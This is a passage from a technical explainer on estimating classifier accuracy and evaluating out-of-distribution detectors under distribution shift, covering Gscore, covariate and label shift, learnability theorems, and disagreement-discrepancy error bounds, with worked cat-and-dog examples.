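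Another option is to remove the flagged inputs and estimate accuracy on the rest. That accuracy is 78% in the example, and it is the relevant figure if people handle everything the detector flags. But if the detector and ATC use the same score, and the detector's threshold is at least as high as ATC's, ATC counts every accepted input as correct and estimates 100% accuracy. To avoid this error, one can apply the same filter to the labelled source images and refit ATC on those that remain. The closed-set assumption still fails, because 80 of the 640 accepted photographs show aeroplanes.

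### Evaluating a detector without labels

A detector's performance can also change on new data, and measuring it normally requires marking which inputs are unfamiliar. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Zhang, Deng and Zheng, 2023) applies the regression idea from accuracy estimation to this problem. Zhang, Deng and Zheng observed that a detector's scores on a mix of known and unknown inputs tend to form two clusters, one for each, and that AUROC is higher when the clusters are further apart.

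Their statistic, Gscore, measures that separation. The simplest version uses the K-means algorithm to divide the scores into two groups, then takes the distance between the group averages. A more complex version first models the scores of known images from a held-out set, which works better when the groups overlap or differ greatly in size. Zhang and colleagues fitted a line from Gscore to AUROC on 150 labeled mixed sets and tested it on 50 others with different unknown images. They report a strong correlation and say that the method works even on test sets of 50 images.

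The main experiments mixed ordinary CIFAR-10 images with unfamiliar ones, so the known images were not themselves shifted. A shift such as fog could mislead the method, because K-means always returns two groups, even when the set contains no new classes. If a test set held only foggy photographs of cats and dogs, with scores near 0.95 for the clearer ones and near 0.60 for the blurrier ones, the groups would look well separated and the line could predict a high AUROC. But the set would contain no unknown inputs, so a threshold between the two groups would flag only cats and dogs.

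## What has to be assumed about the shift

Every method for either task, including Gscore, needs some assumption about what has changed in the new data. For accuracy estimation, the assumption has to determine the labels of the new inputs. For detection, it has to limit where the unknown classes can lie among the inputs.

### The same inputs with different labels

Suppose an animal shelter has a sensor at its door that registers only whether an animal is small or large. A classifier calls small animals cats and large animals dogs. In the town where engineers trained it, half the animals are small, and all of those are cats. Of the large ones, 80% are dogs and the rest are large cats. In a second town, half the animals are again small, but small dogs are popular there:

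| | Small animals (half) | Large animals (half) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 100% cats | 80% dogs | 90% |
| Second town | 20% cats | 80% dogs | 50% |

The unlabelled data from the two towns are identical, so the classifier produces the same logits in both. Average confidence, ATC, the nuclear norm and MDE must therefore each give the same accuracy estimate for both towns, however much unlabelled data is collected.

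Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Proposition 1. Suppose we know the labelled source distribution and the unlabelled target distribution perfectly. We can then work out the accuracy of any given classifier on the target if and only if this knowledge and our assumptions about the shift leave only one possibility for $P_T(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input.

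Anyone who knows $P_T(y \mid x)$ can calculate how often a classifier is right. For the converse, suppose two versions of $P_T(y \mid x)$ both fit everything known. With two classes, one can build a classifier that, wherever the versions differ, predicts the class that is less likely under the first version than under the second. This classifier is less accurate under the first version, but an estimator receives the same data either way, so it can't estimate both accuracies correctly. In the shelter, the versions differ only for small animals, and a classifier that calls them all dogs correctly classifies 0% of them in the first town and 80% in the second.

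The proof concerns methods that have to work for every classifier. The accuracy of a particular classifier can stay the same when the labels change. If 90% of the small animals in a third town are cats and 90% of the large ones are dogs, the original classifier is still right 90% of the time.

Therefore, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift, and Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues accept the same limit for MOVAL. How much this matters depends on the data. The correct label for a clear photograph of a cat is the same in any town. The correct label for a given input is more likely to change when the input leaves out something relevant, as when a faulty pipeline replaces a subscriber's activity with zeros.

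### Covariate shift and label shift

Two common assumptions each leave only one possible $P_T(y \mid x)$. Strict covariate shift keeps $P(y \mid x)$ fixed and requires every target input to be possible under the source. Label shift keeps $P(x \mid y)$ fixed, so only the class proportions change.

Under either assumption, an engineer can apply importance weighting to the labelled source data. The estimated error rates are

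$$\hat{e}_{\text{covariate}} = \mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x) \neq y]\right], \qquad \hat{e}_{\text{label}} = \mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x) \neq y]\right],$$

where the averages run over source examples.

A sample of 1,000 labelled animals from the first town contains 500 small cats, 400 large dogs and 100 large cats. The classifier mislabels all 100 large cats and no other animals. A new shelter then registers 250 small animals and 750 large ones, without labels.

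Large animals have become 1.5 times as common, so under covariate shift each one gets a weight of 1.5. The 100 mistakes then count as 150, and the estimated accuracy is 85%. Under label shift, the engineer works out the number of cats. Five-sixths of the source cats were small and none of the dogs were, so 250 small animals imply 300 cats, half as many as before. Each cat gets a weight of 0.5, the 100 mistakes count as 50, and the estimated accuracy is 95%.

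Each answer is exact if its assumption holds. The sensor readings can't show which assumption holds, but knowing why the data changed might. The result is covariate shift if the new shelter turns away some small animals of either species, and label shift if it simply attracts more dogs, of the usual sizes.

Garg and colleagues make the same point with two normal distributions, one for each class, and state that the two error rates differ for every classifier. A sign error in their proof hides some exceptions. The error rates agree if the source has equal numbers of both classes and the classifier's threshold lies halfway between the two curves. But they generally differ, so no method can be right under both assumptions.

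The weights can also be hard to obtain. Under label shift, the engineer can estimate the class proportions only if the classes look different enough. If cats and dogs were equally likely to be small, the engineer couldn't tell from the sensor readings how many of each had arrived. Under covariate shift, the engineer needs the ratio of two densities to compute the weights, and this ratio is hard to estimate for photographs. If the source contains no fog, the ratio for a foggy photograph is undefined.

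One shortcut is to weight source examples by the classifier's confidence instead of by the whole input. This assumes that predictions made with the same confidence are correct equally often on source and target. Garg and colleagues tested the shortcut after temperature scaling. Its estimation error was 6.50 percentage points on natural ImageNet shifts, about eight times that of ATC with entropy, and 26.96 points on new subpopulations in LIVING-17, more than twice ATC's. Its assumption is much easier to state than ATC's but evidently fitted these shifts less well.

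### What a detector needs from the unknown classes

In the second town, every animal is a cat or a dog, so a detector of new classes should accept them all. Such a detector is hard to build because it is trained only on known classes but must reject new ones, which may look like anything.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask when detection is possible in principle. They call detection learnable for a family of known and unknown distributions if some algorithm, trained only on known classes, approaches the lowest achievable error rate as its training set grows. It must do so for every member of the family, whatever the share of unknown inputs.

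The first obstacle is that known and unknown inputs can overlap. Suppose 10% of cat and dog photographs and 30% of aeroplane photographs are identical grey smears, and the rest are easy to tell apart. A detector that accepts the smears misses 30% of the aeroplanes, and one that flags them rejects 10% of the cats and dogs. If aeroplanes make up a share $\pi$ of the test set, the error rates are $0.3\pi$ and $0.1(1-\pi)$ respectively, so accepting is better only when $\pi$ is below 25%. The training photographs contain no aeroplanes, so they can't be used to estimate $\pi$.

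Fang and colleagues turn this into a condition on the lowest achievable error rates:

$$\inf_h R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\,\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi\,\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here $R_{\text{in}}$, $R_{\text{out}}$ and $R_\pi$ are the error rates on known inputs, unknown inputs and the mixture, respectively. In the example, if the classifier makes no mistakes, the right-hand side is zero, because a detector that accepts everything makes no errors on cats and dogs, and one that flags everything makes none on aeroplanes. The left-hand side is 7.5% at $\pi = 0.25$. Learnability requires the two sides to be equal for every $\pi$. Fang and colleagues prove that overlap makes this impossible whenever the available detectors include one that is perfect or nearly perfect on known inputs and another that is perfect or nearly perfect on unknown inputs.

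A detector can still be useful when the problem is "not learnable", because the theorem only rules out reaching the best error rate for every possible share of aeroplanes. In this example, a detector that ranks the clear cats and dogs first, the smears next and the clear aeroplanes last has an AUROC of 0.985. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) redo the analysis for the usual evaluation metrics. They again prove several impossibility theorems, and again find that some of the conditions may not hold in practice.

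Detection can still fail when the distributions don't overlap. A finite training set leaves gaps, and if an unknown class may occupy any of them, a detector can't tell a new kind of cat photograph from a photograph of an aeroplane. For detectors that threshold a neural network's softmax or energy score, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable for all non-overlapping distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so meeting it helps little in practice.

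Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthen this negative result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They show that detection can still be impossible without overlap, even when any kind of detector is allowed and the algorithm determines when it has seen enough examples. This disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

One sufficient assumption is that every unknown input is more than some known distance $\tau$ from every known input. A detector can then accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unknown input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the region of known inputs. If that region has a limited size, the engineer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Instead of a minimum distance, we can assume that the density of known inputs changes only gradually.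 If the density is well above zero at some point, it is then also above zero nearby, so unknown inputs cannot occur there.

These results help explain why detectors work well on digits or textures but badly on new classes that resemble the old ones. Fang and colleagues say that detecting similar classes may not be learnable, and they leave the theory of that case as an open question. A network can also make classes overlap in its features when their images don't overlap. For example, a network trained on cats gave dogs nearly the same features.

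A detector fails when new inputs overlap with known ones, whereas an estimator can fail even when only the labels have changed. The two tasks can even require opposite things of the inputs. Estimating accuracy by importance weighting under covariate shift requires every target input to lie where the source has examples, while a detector needs the unknown classes to lie where the source has none.

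### Bounds in place of estimates

Someone deciding whether to keep a system in service may be satisfied with a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, derive one from a simple identity. Write $e_S$ and $e_T$ for the classifier's error rates on source and target, and $D_S(f, g)$ and $D_T(f, g)$ for how often $f$ and $g$ disagree there. If $y^*$ gives the true label of every input, then

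$$e_T = e_S + D_T(f, y^*) - D_S(f, y^*).$$

Nobody knows $y^*$ on the target, so they replace it with a critic $c$, the hostile second classifier described earlier. Its extra disagreement with $f$ on the target is the disagreement discrepancy. If the true labels produce no more of it than the critic does, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$e_T \le e_S + D_T(f, c) - D_S(f, c) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}},$$

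where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of source and target examples used to measure these rates.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of source images, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source images and 27% of target images. With 10,000 images from each and $\delta = 0.01$, the square root adds 3.4 points. The error rate on target images is at most 38.4%, so the accuracy is at least 61.6%. Small test sets make the bound much looser. Some of Rosenfeld and Garg's test sets had only 68 images, and at that size the square root alone adds at least 18 points.

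The critic has to be simple, because an unrestricted one could agree with the classifier on every source image and disagree on every target image, which would make the bound useless. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear functions of the network's features or logits. They argue that nobody chooses the true labels to make the classifier look bad, and that earlier experiments found simple functions of such features that label shifted data well. The condition is plausible, but an engineer can't confirm it without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, it is equivalent to the bound itself.

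The second town violates the condition. Its sensor readings match those of the first, so no critic can disagree with the classifier more often there. The bound is therefore still about 10% plus the sampling term, but the true error rate is 50%. Mishra and Liu account for this by adding a term $\lambda$, the lowest total of source and target error that any one classifier in the chosen class can achieve. For the shelter, $\lambda$ is 10 + 50 = 60 points. Adding it gives a bound of 70%, which is valid but too loose to be useful. Mishra and Liu then set $\lambda$ to zero by assuming the same labelling on source and target. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, confirms that one can't generally estimate $\lambda$ without test labels.

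Mishra and Liu's method, ODD, eases the conflict between the critic's two objectives where source and target overlap. It trains another classifier to tell source images from target images, then reduces the critic's reward for disagreement on target images that resemble source images. ODD also assumes that, within the overlap, the original classifier is at least as accurate on the target as on the source. The second town violates that assumption too, because the overlap there is complete.

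Mishra and Liu compared the two bounds with ordinary estimators on a wide range of shifts, mostly in image data. Coverage is the share of shifts on which the true accuracy was at least as high as the predicted accuracy. "Without correction" means they left out the square root.

| Method | Mean absolute error (points) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ATC with entropy | 6.63 | 28.6% |
| COT | 6.95 | 25.3% |
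| Disagreement bound, features | 28.41 | 100% |
| Disagreement bound, logits | 15.25 | 98.9% |
| Disagreement bound, logits, without correction | 9.96 | 68.1% |
| ODD, features | 25.38 | 98.9% |
| ODD, logits | 11.90 | 93.4% |
| ODD, logits, without correction | 9.43 | 49.5% |

An estimator that was too high as often as too low would have a coverage of about 50%. ATC's coverage of 28.6% means that it overestimated accuracy on more than two-thirds of the shifts, by 8.2 points on average when it did. The original bound on logits almost never overestimated accuracy, but it was typically about 15 points too low. ODD reduced that gap by more than three points. With $\delta = 0.01$, the bound should hold about 99% of the time, but ODD's held only 93.4% of the time. Mishra and Liu suspect that ODD sometimes overestimates the overlap. Where only ODD's bound failed, it overestimated accuracy by 2.5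 points on average, which many users could tolerate.

One could also make ATC safer by subtracting a fixed margin from its estimates. Rosenfeld and Garg tried shifting and rescaling the ordinary estimators, fitting the adjustments on all but one dataset and testing them on the remaining one. The adjusted estimators fell somewhat short of the intended coverage and had larger errors than the disagreement bound.

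Both bounds are less reliable for networks trained to make source and target features indistinguishable, a common way to adapt a classifier to new data. A critic with a discrepancy of $\Delta$ can be used to tell source from target with accuracy $(1 + \Delta)/2$. If, after training, nothing can tell them apart with more than 60% accuracy, no critic can have a discrepancy above 20 points, however high the true error is. For networks trained this way, coverage on logits fell to 75.0% for the original bound and 73.3% for ODD.

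Both bounds also have the weakness described in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, which even unlimited data would not remove. The paper's replacement training loss found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the cases tested. The original bound's high coverage therefore suggests that the true labels usually fall well short of the worst case, which also explains why the bound is so loose.

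Rosenfeld and Garg assume that every input belongs to a known class, but the inequality could hold for unknown classes too. The classifier is wrong about every aeroplane, so it disagrees with the true label on each one. If a simple critic can disagree with the classifier on aeroplanes while still agreeing with it on the source, the bound includes those errors. If the aeroplanes have the same features as cats or dogs, the critic can't do this, and the bound may fail for the same reason a detector does.
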